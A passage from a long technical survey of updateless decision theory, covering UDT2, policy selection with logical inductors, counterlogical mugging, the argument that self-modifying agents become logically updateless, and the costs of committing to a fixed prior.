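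An ordinary computer can find the 10,000th digit of pi almost instantly, so a planner will be uncertain about that digit only if its computing budget is tiny. Omega could use a much later digit, but a planner with a large enough budget could calculate that one too. The same agent may therefore pay when Omega uses one digit and refuse when Omega uses another.

### UDT2: choosing when to stop thinking

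Dai had proposed a similar idea, UDT2, in a January 2011 email, later reposted in *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*. A UDT2 agent decides which program to turn itself into and how long to think before it does so.

Dai wanted to solve a problem that arises when two agents with very different amounts of computing time play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Agent A must answer within 10^100 steps, while agent B has vastly more. As B works out the consequences of its options, it will probably simulate A and learn what A does. B then treats A's choice as settled and defects.

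In Dai's solution, A turns itself into a program, K, that simulates the original A and B. K cooperates only if both of them turn themselves into K before a deadline. If B discovers that A has become K, it can prove that A will defect unless B becomes K in time. Becoming K is then B's best option, and the two cooperate.

A UDT2 agent keeps refining its mathematical probabilities and periodically pauses to decide whether to become another program. At each pause, it estimates how well things would go if it became each possible program now. One of those programs amounts to thinking for another period and then estimating again, so nobody has to set the planning budget in advance.

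How long an agent thinks can matter because others may respond to it. In one of Dai's examples, Omega spends 10^100 steps predicting which of a million boxes the agent will choose, then puts $1 million in every box except that one. The agent gets only slightly more time than Omega had. No box is a better answer than any other, and the agent does well if its calculation is hard to predict. UDT 1.0 and 1.1 compare only the outputs an agent might give, so they don't account for how predictable the calculation is. Dai originally considered UDT2 the most promising fix but was not very happy with it by the time of the repost.

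### Policy selection: an early stage chooses for a later one

UDT2 never received a precise definition. Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, defines a similar procedure in terms of logical inductors. The agent runs an inductor to an early stage, f(n), and uses the prices at that stage to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor on to stage n, and the policy turns the later prices into an action:

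**Policy selection:** π* = the policy π that maximises E_f(n)[u | my policy is π]; the agent then does π*(P_n)

Here E_f(n) is the expected value according to the prices at stage f(n), and P_n is all the prices at stage n. The function f determines how updateless the agent is. If f is the natural logarithm, an agent that acts on its prices from stage 1,000,000 chooses its policy using the prices from about stage 14.

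By day 14, the inductor may not have started trading statements about a problem as large as number 1,000,000. Demski therefore has it estimate how each policy would do on an unspecified problem for which day 14 is the planning stage. The agent will learn the actual number later, and what the policy does can depend on it. The agent also follows a randomly chosen policy from time to time. Otherwise, if it started out believing that an option worth 10 was worth −10, it might never take that option and so never correct the mistake. The list of policies it considers has to grow slowly. If the list grew too quickly, most of the estimates would be inaccurate, and the agent would tend to pick policies it overrated.

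In counterlogical mugging, a policy-selection agent learns to pay as long as the digit is too hard to calculate at stage f(n). The procedure also solves Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. In both problems, the predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box and leave an open one containing $1,000. In the variant, an updateful agent simulates the predictor, treats the contents of the closed box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can still learn that such agents take both, so it leaves the closed box empty.

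Under policy selection, the planner chooses a policy early enough for the predictor to reproduce the choice. Because the predictor responds to that policy, the planner chooses one that takes only the closed box, and the agent gets the $1 million. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take only that box, the planner can do slightly better with a policy that takes both boxes just under 5% of the time.

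Demski (2018) distinguishes these two successes in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. The agent in Agent Simulates Predictor benefits from taking one box, whereas the agent that pays in the mugging is worse off, and the gain goes to another possible version of it that it no longer believes in. Someone could therefore find updateless reasoning compelling in the first problem and still refuse to pay Omega.

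Policy selection fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. Staying put is worth 5 and crossing the bridge is worth 10, but if the agent crosses as one of its random experiments, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. An agent that isn't experimenting should cross. But suppose its early inductor had a proof that crossing leads to 0. The agent would then cross only as an experiment, so crossing would lead to 0. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" can also prove S. So it seems the agent will eventually prove that crossing leads to 0 and refuse to cross from then on. A smaller planning budget only delays this, provided the budget keeps growing. Demski presented this argument as a sketch, and the researcher Paul Christiano questioned it in the comments.

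In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight". Its successes are long-run results that depend on a good choice of f, and it offers no guidance on choosing f. The planner also can't change the policy after choosing it, although a clever policy might imitate better ones that it discovers later.

### Too little thinking or too much

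In a reply to Garrabrant, Dai raised the problem of choosing the planning budget. If the budget is too small, the planner's probabilities may be so noisy that it makes a terrible choice, but with too large a budget it calculates facts it would have done better not to calculate.

Both mistakes can occur in counterlogical mugging, where the planner pays only if it gives "odd" a probability above 9%. A very early inductor might price "odd" at 5 cents for no good reason. Paying then seems to lose $4.50 on average, so the planner refuses. With a late inductor, the planner refuses because it knows that the digit is even. The planner reliably pays only if it stops after the prices have become sensible but before the inductor can work out the digit, and there may be no such point if the digit is easy to compute.

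If f grows more slowly, the agent pays in more muggings, but its policies take longer to become reasonable. Demski thinks this trade-off is unavoidable. An agent that treats an easily calculated digit as uncertain has to take other strange possibilities seriously too.

Commenters suggested ways around the problem. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and decide then how to respond. Demski replied that an inductor's initial beliefs aren't good enough to recognise a mugging. Richard Ngo proposed adding a layer in which an earlier stage, f(f(n)), decides how to use stage f(n). Martín Soto, who had worked on such schemes with Demski, answered that extra layers give more protection against learning too much but leave the first decision to an even less informed planner. Soto considers the problem unsolvable in general, because an agent that stops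 at the right point must know which facts to leave open, and it can know this only if it has already thought about them or happened to start with a good prior.

In answer to Ngo, Demski favoured using human intuitions about which facts to leave open. An AI might give up control to beings that humans don't think exist if it leaves too many facts open, or miss opportunities to cooperate if it leaves too few open.

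UDT2's planner can always decide to think for longer, which seems to avoid the dilemma, but it has to make that decision with its early beliefs, as Demski (2019) points out in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. Those beliefs must at least reflect how unreliable they are, or the planner may commit too soon. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about beliefs at that stage. Ideally, the early beliefs would allow for everything that later computation might reveal, so that a policy chosen with them would respond well to any result. One name for such beliefs is a thin prior, and Demski reported in 2019 that nobody had found one. The dilemma becomes harder when several agents each stand to gain by committing first.

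A small budget also can't help with facts that the agent has from the start. In another of Demski's examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs the agent only if it will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers, but would rather do it than never exist. A planner that doesn't yet know whether the agent exists will choose to have it plant them. But if the agent's axioms or sensory data imply that it exists, the planner may know this before it chooses anything. The planner then has no reason to have the agent plant flowers, so the creator never runs it.

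### What would follow if the digit were different

An agent that plans before calculating the digit can easily consider the case where the digit is odd, because as far as it knows, the digit may be odd. Once the agent has calculated that the digit is even, considering the odd case raises the problem of logical counterfactuals.

Garrabrant and colleagues use Fermat's last theorem to illustrate the difficulty. In 1993, a mathematician could have given an informative answer about elliptic curves when asked what would follow if the theorem were false. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, standard logic lets us derive anything from its falsehood, including 1 = 2. The earlier answer seems more reasonable, but it is hard to say why.

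A logical inductor may give reasonable probabilities conditional on a statement that is later disproved, but this is not guaranteed. Its probabilities must allow for the statement until the theorem process rules it out, and they will probably be reasonable if the disproof takes a long time to arrive. In the limit, however, the statement has probability zero, so probabilities conditional on it need not make sense.

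Policy selection avoids the question by going back to a stage when the possibility was still open. Demski argues that people find such counterfactuals natural because they look at decision problems from the outside. An observer can put different agents into the same problem and compare the results, while the agent inside the problem is one particular program in one particular world. By returning to an earlier stage, the agent recovers something like the observer's view. Each stage gives a slightly different version of that view, and Demski sees no reason to call any one of them correct. If he is right, what would have happened if the digit were odd depends partly on how much computation the agent uses to consider it.

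### Doubts from universal inductors

The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor considered the opposite extreme, an agent whose inductor has already run for a very long time. The argument uses a universal inductor, which *universal inductors* defines as a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite bit strings that is also a logical inductor without any list of theorems. If such an inductor receives enough of the first binary digits of pi, its limiting beliefs assign high probability to the true values of later digits.

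Suppose this agent faces the mugging. If the digit is one for which Omega asks for money, the agent is almost certain of this and chooses a policy of refusing. If the digit is one for which Omega pays, a policy of paying when asked costs almost nothing, because the agent is almost certain that Omega will never ask. With the sums used above, the agent receives $0 or $100 and never pays. If the two cases are equally likely, it averages $50, which is more than the $45 from always paying.

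For this to work, the agent has to recognise the true digit even when Omega is simulating a world in which the digit is different. Diffractor doubts that Omega could consistently alter the agent's calculation to produce the false digit. The inductor's traders include every efficient program, and they calculate pi in countless ways. Some use methods that nobody has invented yet, some work on encrypted data, and some check for tampering. To make them all arrive at the false digit, Omega would have to change more and more of mathematics.

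Omega might instead alter only the calculations it can recognise, but then whether Omega pays would depend on how the agent thinks. Suppose two inductors both know that the digit is one for which Omega pays. In the first, most of the influential traders calculate pi in a form that Omega doesn't recognise. Inside the simulation, that inductor still knows the true digit, realises that it is being simulated and pays. The second uses methods that Omega recognises, so in the simulation it believes the false digit and refuses to pay, and Omega rewards only the first. Diffractor concludes that the problem is unfair, and that policy selection and self-modification can handle the hard cases but don't provide a principled solution.

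One commenter objected that the problem was always meant to involve digits the agent can't calculate in advance, which an inductor can't predict. This seems right, so the argument casts little doubt on Garrabrant's small planner, which chooses its program before it can predict the digit.

Another commenter proposed a version in which nobody has to imagine pi being different. Before anyone can calculate the digit, Omega estimates how likely the agent is to pay later if the digit turns out to be even. Everyone then gains enough computing power to find the digit. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $100 with the probability it estimated, and if it is even, Omega asks for $10. An agent that Omega correctly expects to pay averages $45, and one that Omega correctly expects to refuse gets nothing. An agent can therefore have a reason to be updateless about a digit even if logical counterfactuals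 make no sense.

Diffractor also argues that agents should leave open only the facts that a predictor varies. Suppose Omega bases its game on the second of two random bits. The first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it 75% of the time. Omega pays $2 if the second bit is 1 and the agent would have paid $1 had that bit been 0. The agent may look at the first bit before choosing a policy.

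| First bit | Value of a policy of paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25 | Pay |
| 0 | 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25 | Refuse |

An agent that looks first averages 62.5 cents, while one that always pays averages 50 cents. This assumes that Omega holds the first bit fixed when it considers the other value of the second bit. If Omega imagines the first bit changing as well, the agent does better by choosing its policy before it looks.

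If the same holds for mathematical facts, as Diffractor suggests, a single planning budget is crude, because it separates easy facts from hard ones, while the agent needs to separate the facts that predictors vary from those they hold fixed. Omega may vary an easy fact, and a hard one may be safe to use. In 2019, Demski still thought it wise to be updateless about observations but no longer thought this made sense for mathematics. Demski was uncomfortable with treating the two so differently, because there seems to be no clear division between them.

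## The claim that agents which gain computation and rewrite themselves become updateless

Garrabrant claims that any agent that gains computation over time and can rewrite itself becomes updateless, whichever decision theory it starts with. An agent that starts with little computation, expects to have more and can edit its own code is already in the position of Garrabrant's small planner, which chooses a program for a more powerful machine. Such an agent may therefore end up not updating on mathematical facts, even if nobody designed it that way.

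### The argument

Garrabrant finds the idea of a "son of X" unsatisfying. To predict what an X agent will do, one has to work out what it will turn into and then what that unfamiliar successor will do. The idea also lacks support of its own, since anyone with good reasons to like the successor's way of deciding would describe it directly and wouldn't call it the son of something else. The argument identifies this obscure agent with a more familiar one:

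1. An agent that uses decision procedure X has little computation now, expects to have more later and can rewrite itself.
2. It uses its present computation to choose the program it will run later.
3. That program may act on the results of harder computations, but the agent chooses it without knowing those results.
4. A logically updateless agent is one that follows a policy it chose without knowing the results of the harder computations.
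5. "Son of X" means the program that an X agent would choose to become.
6. Therefore, when an X agent gains computation over time, son of X is the logically updateless version of X.

Suppose an agent has ten seconds of computation now and will have ten hours later. It knows that it will face two problems. The first is a counterlogical mugging with the usual sums, in which Omega will use a digit of pi that takes an hour to calculate and will base its prediction on whichever program the agent chooses. The second is a quiz that pays the agent $100 if it correctly says whether a certain large number is prime, which takes two hours to work out. After ten seconds, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the digit being odd and 1/2 to the number being prime.

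| Program for the later agent | Mugging | Quiz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess in the quiz, and pay Omega when asked | $45 | $50 | $95 |
| Calculate both answers, then do whatever looks best | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Calculate both answers, use the one for the quiz, and pay Omega when asked | $45 | $100 | $145 |

The ten-second agent chooses the program worth $145. Three hours into its run, the later agent knows both answers. If the digit is even, it still pays Omega, although it knows that paying will bring it nothing.

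### Whether the claim is true by definition

If the agent faced only the quiz, no program would do better than "calculate the answer, then do whatever looks best", so it would choose to keep updating. Under the argument's definition, the later agent would still count as updateless, because it would be following a policy that the ten-second agent chose under its own prior. Yet it would act exactly like an agent that updates on everything it learns. Read this way, the claim is nearly true by definition and doesn't predict any particular behaviour.

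The claim has distinctive consequences only if the agent expects to meet predictors like Omega that respond to its policy. Even then, the rewritten agent need not reason like a UDT agent. For example, if a CDT agent expected someone to give a large reward to agents that always choose the alphabetically first option, it might rewrite itself to choose that way.

An agent that can rewrite itself also won't necessarily do so. A naive chooser wrongly expects to carry out its plans, so it leaves its code alone, calculates the digit and refuses to pay. An agent that cares only about the next minute has no reason to improve decisions it will make in three hours. And an agent won't pay $50 for a rewrite that it expects to be worth $45. The argument assumes that the agent looks ahead, predicts its own behaviour correctly and can change that behaviour cheaply.

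### Which moment's prior governs

The agent chooses its program using whatever it has calculated by then, so the result depends on when it chooses. Suppose an agent calculates the digits of pi in order and will face three muggings, each based on a different digit. It reaches these digits after five seconds, thirty minutes and five hours, and all three are even. Omega makes its predictions after any rewrite and asks for the money after ten hours.

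| When the agent fixes its program | Five-second digit | Thirty-minute digit | Five-hour digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After ten seconds | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| After one hour | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Never | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

How a CDT agent rewrites itself also depends on when it can do so. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on a reference website, describes a CDT agent that gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7am and will face Newcomb's problem at 9am. If Omega will base its prediction on a scan of the agent at 8am, a rewrite at 7am can affect the prediction, so the agent has its later self take only the closed box and gets $1 million. If Omega scanned the agent at 6am, the agent regards the prediction as beyond its influence, so it has its later self take both boxes and gets $1,000. Omega foresees the rewrite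 in either case, so the earlier scan is just as informative as the later one.

Logical decision theory is Arbital's name for the family that includes UDT and FDT. Son of CDT follows such a theory for predictions and copies that depend on its state after 7am, and it follows CDT for earlier ones. The agent doesn't need to know which of these problems it will face, because it can choose a program that handles all of them. But this "updateless version of CDT" is quite different from UDT. As with the coin, a ten-second CDT agent that Omega has already examined chooses a program that refuses, even though the agent doesn't know the digit.

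An EDT agent treats its rewrite as evidence about what Omega saw at 6am, so it will have its later self take only the closed box in both cases. An EDT agent's decision depends on what it has already observed. In the computer scientist Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, the second box is transparent too. An EDT agent that has seen $1 million inside takes both boxes, because its choice can no longer change its estimate of what the box contains.

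### Rewriting at every step

An agent that can rewrite itself once can probably do so again. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, all the later agents it creates will treat the time of the first rewrite as special. Suppose the first rewrite happens at 7am, and the resulting agent, son of CDT, considers another at noon. A successor that treated noon as the dividing line would take both boxes whenever Omega had scanned it between 7am and noon, so it would get $1,000 where son of CDT would get $1 million. Son of CDT already takes these predictions into account, so it has no reason to create such a successor.

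If an agent can rewrite itself from its first second, its beliefs in that second govern everything it does afterwards only if the first program it chooses settles everything. The agent could instead choose the program "think for another ten seconds, then choose again", as a UDT2 agent can. Suppose that more thinking would improve its other decisions by an average of g dollars, but that there is a probability r that it would calculate the digit Omega is going to use. Calculating the digit would cost the agent the $45 it could expect from the mugging, so it should wait if g is greater than 45r, which is $4.50 when r is 10%. The agent has to estimate g and r with its earliest beliefs, however, so those beliefs determine how much influence the later ones will have.

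The earliest choice binds only if the successor also keeps to it. In a discussion of Newcomb's problem, Schwarz describes how an agent could ensure this by turning its future self into an automaton that executes the plan without making its own decisions. This works for a simple instruction such as "take one box". But Garrabrant's planner wants its successor to use ten hours of computation on problems the planner can't solve, so the successor can't be a simple automaton. If the successor is instead free to reconsider and still reasons as X does, it will abandon the plan to pay Omega once it calculates the digit.

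In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*, Garrabrant argues that a reflectively stable agent needs a single centre of control that stays the same throughout its existence. This centre must be simple enough for the agent to follow at the start, when it has little computation, and the much more powerful later agent must keep working on the centre's behalf. The argument that son of X is updateless assumes that the planner can arrange this, but nobody has shown how a weak planner could do so in general.

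### Replies to the argument

One commenter asked why anyone needs to study son of X separately. If we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't, we have a problem whether or not it replaces itself. This is a good reply to Garrabrant's complaint that son of X is opaque, because we often trust an expert's choice that we couldn't have predicted. But how far we should trust X may depend on how much it has computed. We might trust an agent's judgement after ten hours but not after ten seconds, and in Garrabrant's argument the ten-second agent chooses the successor. The commenter accepted that a poor decision theory or prior would do some harm, but thought that other problems in building safe AI were much more urgent.

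Another commenter objected that an agent that rewrites itself considers only possibilities still in its future. For example, in Nesov's original mugging, an updateful agent that rewrites itself only after hearing of the game will still refuse to pay. Similarly, Kosoy (2015) notes in *Superrationality in arbitrary games* that rewriting itself does not help a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem if Omega inspects the agent before it can start. The same is true of Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail case, where the researcher already has the AI's code.

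This commenter concluded that the real problem is to define an agent's values so that they cover such possibilities from the start. Rewriting can then preserve those values, but it can't restore concerns the agent has already lost. The commenter suggested that an agent's instances in different situations should share one definition of value but use different decision algorithms and cooperate as unrelated agents would. Dai replied that such cooperation might be possible and asked how anyone could know. The commenter also admitted being "utterly confused" about what such values would be.

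The objection shows that becoming son of X is not as good as being updateless from the beginning. It doesn't refute Garrabrant's argument, which concerns only computations the agent has yet to do. But it limits the claim's scope, since most agents will have learned a good deal before they can rewrite themselves.

Another reply concerned the planner's choice of successor. Garrabrant's construction lets the planner choose any program, which can go badly when several agents read each other's code. Kosoy considers players who each choose a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. With the payoffs from Dai's example of UDT and CDT agents, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player chooses a program that cooperates 10% of the time if it recognises its own code in the other program, and otherwise always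 defects. Both players then average 1.1. If one player switched to a program that the other program didn't recognise, the other program would always defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1. So neither player has a reason to switch, although both would get 2 if they always cooperated.

Kosoy describes this as an infinite tower of threats. Each program threatens to defect against any player who doesn't follow the 10% rule, and also against any player who doesn't make the same threat, and so on. Kosoy proposes allowing threats only up to some finite level. Nothing then enforces the highest threat, so the players have no reason to make it, and then no reason to make each threat below it. Kosoy believes, but does not prove, that with a single level of threats, mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

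A commenter on Garrabrant's argument proposed a restriction with the same aim. The successor would be a limited agent with access to an oracle, a powerful component that only reports how well each possible policy would do. Dai doubted that this would restrict much. At any point, the limited agent could decide that it had thought enough and take the action "construct this other agent and transfer my resources to it", where the other agent could be any program.

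The commenter answered that agents have limited time to act. For the restriction to work in general, however, the combined computing time of all future agents might have to be too short to simulate even the first agent's oracle, and the commenter conceded that this requirement might be too harsh. Limiting memory might work better, because agents that run one after another can reuse the same memory, while their running times add up. Neither suggestion came with a proof, so Dai's objection stands for now.

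Demski makes a related point about policy selection. If the early inductor can choose any program, it hardly matters that the program receives the later prices, because the program could rebuild the inductor or replace it with some other system of beliefs. Policy selection would then be much the same as son of X. But most policies that do well in the standard problems run quickly and rely on the later inductor for the difficult reasoning. One of them just picks the available action with the highest expected value. Demski would like good policies to have a structure that people can read, which would also answer Garrabrant's complaint about opacity.

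A limit on running time might also make the chosen policy stable. Suppose a policy would replace itself with another that runs about as fast. It could instead look up the later inductor's prediction of what the other policy would do, and do that. Demski therefore thinks a consistency result is probably provable. The result might still be unsatisfying, because it wouldn't show that the original policy has a sensible way to choose which alternatives to imitate.

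### The successor an EDT agent would build

Cole Wyeth's *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) treats the successor of an EDT agent as a serious alternative to UDT. An EDT agent uses everything it knows at the time to choose the best policy it can find, then commits itself to that policy. It may do this again later, when it knows more.

A UDT agent honours the commitments its earlier self would have made, but Wyeth found that updateless decision theorists disagree about how early that self should be. On the strongest view, the commitments date from before the agent existed, because someone may have examined its code when deciding whether to create it. On a weaker view, they date from its creation or shortly afterwards, when it knows some basic facts about the universe.

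The weaker view raises the question of why the agent doesn't make all its commitments at that point. Wyeth answers that it has too little computation to think of them all. A UDT agent gets around this by later using its old beliefs to work out what it would have committed to. Son of EDT instead commits when it realises that a commitment is worthwhile, using the mathematics it knows by then.

Suppose an agent has calculated 5,000 digits of pi before it thinks of counterlogical mugging. A UDT agent whose prior predates those calculations will pay whichever digit Omega uses. An EDT agent can commit to paying for any digit after the 5,000th, but it will refuse when Omega uses an earlier one that it knows to be even. It gives up an expected $45 for each mugging that uses a digit it has already calculated. In return, it never has to act on mathematical beliefs that it had corrected before committing.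 Wyeth considers this a good exchange, mainly because an early mistake about mathematics may make an agent with a fixed prior follow a bad strategy forever.

The advantage shrinks if the agent rewrites itself too soon. Son of EDT might make a binding change at the moment of its creation, when it knows almost nothing, and it would then have much the same problems as UDT. Wyeth suggests there is some hope of avoiding this, because an agent might have to do a lot of mathematics before concluding that it should rewrite itself, and by then it would know a good deal. That depends on how the agent works, and a crude argument for rewriting may not take much mathematics. Wyeth also suggests that EDT wouldn't be at fault, since giving a newborn agent the tools to modify itself is unsafe under any decision theory unless someone can undo the changes and restart it.

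EDT also doesn't tile, so an EDT agent may prefer its later stages to use some other procedure. Wyeth warns that the agent might modify itself in increasingly strange ways until its policy is incomprehensible. This can happen only if the early rewrites leave some later changes undecided, since otherwise the first rewrite would determine the rest. Wyeth suspects that people could still analyse how the final agent behaves in the problems they care about, even if no simple theory describes it.

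Wyeth's account supports a modified form of Garrabrant's claim. Each commitment makes the agent updateless about what it has not yet calculated, but different commitments may rest on different priors. If they do, no single moment's beliefs govern everything the agent does.

### Agents that do not hold a single prior

Martín Soto accepts the argument for idealised agents. An agent that assigns probabilities to everything and always maximises expected value can be sure of not wanting to replace itself only if it keeps its current prior forever. But he doubts that real agents work like this. He thinks they are more like collections of heuristics that a selection process has favoured, and that such a process is very unlikely to produce complete updatelessness.

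Humans seem to be updateless in some situations. Soto's example is retribution, where people punish a wrong even when doing so no longer benefits them. But someone can have a firm disposition to retaliate without having a policy for every possible situation. Soto isn't sure he could even define such a policy using his present beliefs. He compares the difficulty to planning a move in a board game and then discovering that the rules don't allow it. A plan made with confused concepts may not determine what the agent should do once it has better ones.

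Soto thinks real agents are better described by a version of policy selection in which the small planner also learns, but much more slowly than the agent it advises. Such an agent is updateless for a long time, but not forever. Under Demski's logarithmic rule, for example, the planner uses beliefs from about stage 14 for problem number 1,000,000 and from about stage 21 for problem number 1,000,000,000. If the inductor can first calculate a certain even digit at stage 18, the agent will pay in a mugging that uses this digit at the earlier problem and refuse at the later one.

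Soto offers an informal judgement about what selection produces, without an experiment or a proof. On his view, an agent that began as a collection of heuristics could still build a successor with an explicit prior, but it would need a reason to trust its present beliefs enough to do so. If its concepts are as loose as Soto describes, it may also have no definite ranking of all the programs it could become. Garrabrant's argument needs such a ranking, because the planner has to choose the program that looks best.

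### When the claim holds

Garrabrant's claim holds for an agent that meets four conditions:

1. It can rewrite itself before it gains the extra computation, and the rewrite costs less than it expects to gain.
2. It cares about what happens after the rewrite, and it correctly predicts what it would do if it left its code alone.
3. Its probabilities and values are definite enough to rank the programs it could become.
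4. The program it chooses settles its later decisions, and the more powerful successor keeps to that program.

An agent that gains computing power and rewrites itself becomes updateless about whatever it had not yet calculated when it did the rewrite. It will pay Omega only if, at the time of the rewrite, it expected to face problems like this one and still thought an odd digit was likely enough to make paying worthwhile. If it uses CDT, it must also rewrite itself before Omega examines it.

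## What a fixed prior costs, and rules for updating in part

An agent that commits early keeps using the beliefs it had at the time, which may be poor. An agent that updates on everything can correct its mistakes, but it refuses to pay Omega. Several researchers have looked for intermediate rules, under which an agent updates on some facts but not others.

### Using a fact or coordinating with other possible selves

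Martín Soto describes a trade-off that applies to every fact an agent might learn. If the agent lets its action depend on the fact, it can fit the action to the world it is in, but it gives up coordination with the versions of itself that would have learned otherwise. In counterlogical mugging, for example, a version that finds an even digit and cares only about its own case won't pay to benefit the version that would have found an odd one.

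The trade-off disappears if the agent knows exactly which situations lie ahead. Soto imagines an agent that will need a digit of pi only if a quiz-show host asks for it. This agent can commit to calculating the digit for the host and ignoring it everywhere else. Most agents can't list their future situations so precisely, so they have to rely on general rules.

Suppose an agent must choose between always using a certain digit and never using it. With probability m it will face a mugging, where never using the digit gains $45. Otherwise it will face a quiz with a $100 prize, where using the digit gains $50 over guessing. Never using the digit is better only if 45m > 50(1 − m), which means m must be above about 53%. The agent has to estimate m before it knows much about the world.

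Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the choice by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, it has already lost the coordination, and otherwise it is just following its prior.

### When free information helps

Good's theorem seems to rule out such a trade-off, since it implies that free information never hurts. The patient with two possible illnesses illustrates the proof. Suppose a free test comes out positive half the time. A positive result raises the probability of Illness 1 from 40% to 80%, and a negative result lowers it to zero.

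| Choice | Value if positive | Value if negative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 7.8 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Medicine 2 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Better medicine for each result | 7.8 | 10 | 8.9 |

A patient who chooses before the test has to take the same medicine in both columns. A patient who waits can take the best entry in each column, and the average of the best entries is never below the best average. In general, for acts a and possible results E_k:

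**Value of information:** max over a of Σ P(E_k) × EU(a | E_k) ≤ Σ P(E_k) × max over a of EU(a | E_k)

The left side is the value of choosing now, and the right side is the value of choosing after the result. The proof assumes that changing the act in one column does not affect the other columns. Counterfactual mugging violates this assumption, because refusing to pay after a losing toss also removes the prize after a winning one.

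In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz shows that predictors can also make the probabilities depend on whether the agent looks at the evidence. In one case, an agent in Newcomb's problem may look inside the closed box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this offer into account. An EDT agent that looks will take both boxes whatever it sees, so the predictor has probably left the closed box empty. If the agent declines to look and takes only the closed box, that box probably contains $1 million. The proof of Good's theorem uses the same probabilities whether or not the agent looks.

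A CDT agent can have a reason not to look even when the information is irrelevant. In another of Schwarz's cases, the agent chooses between a black box and a white one, and may first check whether it is raining. A predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected the agent to check, and $2 in the white box if she didn't. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely, so without checking it takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it checks, learning that it has done so will make it confident that she foresaw this, and it will take the black box. Before checking, it values that box at only 50 cents, so it prefers not to check.

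The theorem can also fail without any predictor. Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't Look Now*, describe an unmarked clock with 60 possible hand positions, which an observer can read only to within one place. If the hand is at 52, the observer learns only that it is at 51, 52 or 53, and two of these are odd. So whatever the true position, a glance makes the wrong answer to "odd or even?" look 67% likely. If a bet on either answer costs 60 cents and pays $1, an observer who looks will buy the losing bet, while one who doesn't look will buy neither. Good's proof fails here because the possible pieces of evidence overlap.

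Ahmed and Salow propose replacing "look before you leap" with making your act depend on the answer to a question. The agent chooses among all the ways its act could depend on the answer, including ignoring it. These options include every act it could have chosen anyway, so the best of them is at least as good as the best of those acts. This is close to choosing a policy. In the mugging, the options include "pay when asked", so an agent that picks its response in advance loses nothing by seeing the coin. The guarantee holds only if Omega responds to the policy the agent picks. Agents could still lose if Omega punished them merely for having more options.

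### Yudkowsky's reply to Soto

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to describing updateless agents as afraid of information. He held that such an agent learns freely, and that learning means responding to new information as its past self would have wanted. It would have a reason to stay ignorant only if some perverse agent punished it for having learned something, even though doing so also harmed the punisher. An updateless agent can stay consistent with its past self without avoiding any facts, because it doesn't choose actions by what is best in its own branch alone.

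Soto agreed with this account of updatelessness and admitted that his picture of a frightened agent was partly a caricature. For Soto, the choice is whether and how to let a future action depend on a fact. The agent's prior determines that choice, and no rule works for every prior. In the example above, an agent that puts m at 60% ignores the digit, while one that puts it at 40% uses it. Two updateless agents with different priors may also choose policies that conflict.

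Yudkowsky's reply seems right about observations. It is harder to apply to mathematics, because the agent will learn some results while it is still working out what its past self would have wanted. Even where the reply works, it doesn't help an agent whose past self was badly mistaken.

### Mistakes that last forever

Cole Wyeth's *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* focuses on mistakes in the prior. A prior that captures nothing about reality is a set of mistaken beliefs. Bayesians usually answer that agents with reasonable priors will come to agree as evidence accumulates, but an updateless agent can't rely on this because it always compares policies using its original prior. Extending updatelessness to mathematics worsens the problem, since one early mathematical error may then make the agent follow a bad strategy forever.

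Suppose an agent wrongly concludes from its first calculations that a reliable method of proof is worthless, and adopts a policy of ignoring all its results. Even if the agent later finds overwhelming evidence that the method works, it will keep ignoring the results unless its policy makes an exception for this discovery. A better prior would have allowed for the discovery. Wyeth suggests that some carefully built prior, which nobody has constructed, might make nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is smart.

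Demski (2024) makes a similar point in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, using a counterfactual mugging in which Omega returns every week and always uses the same coin toss. With the sums used above, a policy of paying is always worth $45 a week under the prior, so a UDT agent on the losing side pays forever. After two years it has paid $1,040 to benefit a version of itself that never existed. For readers who still think it should pay, Demski replaces the coin with a digit of pi.

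In another of Demski's examples, an agent on Earth assigns some prior probability to Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for being updateful elsewhere. If that probability is one in a thousand, a reward worth more than about $45,000 outweighs the value of paying Omega on Earth. The agent then refuses every mugging, although it can see that it isn't in Lizard World. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about many possible worlds, but a broad prior will contain many possibilities like this one.

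One commenter pointed out that strange priors can mislead any Bayesian agent. If it starts out convinced that a god rewards people after death for not eating apples, it may avoid apples all its life. Demski answered that UDT has this problem and a further one, because a UDT agent can't dismiss a possible world by observing that it is in a different one. Another commenter thought that worlds that reward a behaviour might cancel out those that punish it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel. If he is right, an updateless agent with a broad prior will often act on possibilities unrelated to its actual surroundings.

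### Updating on computations but not on observations

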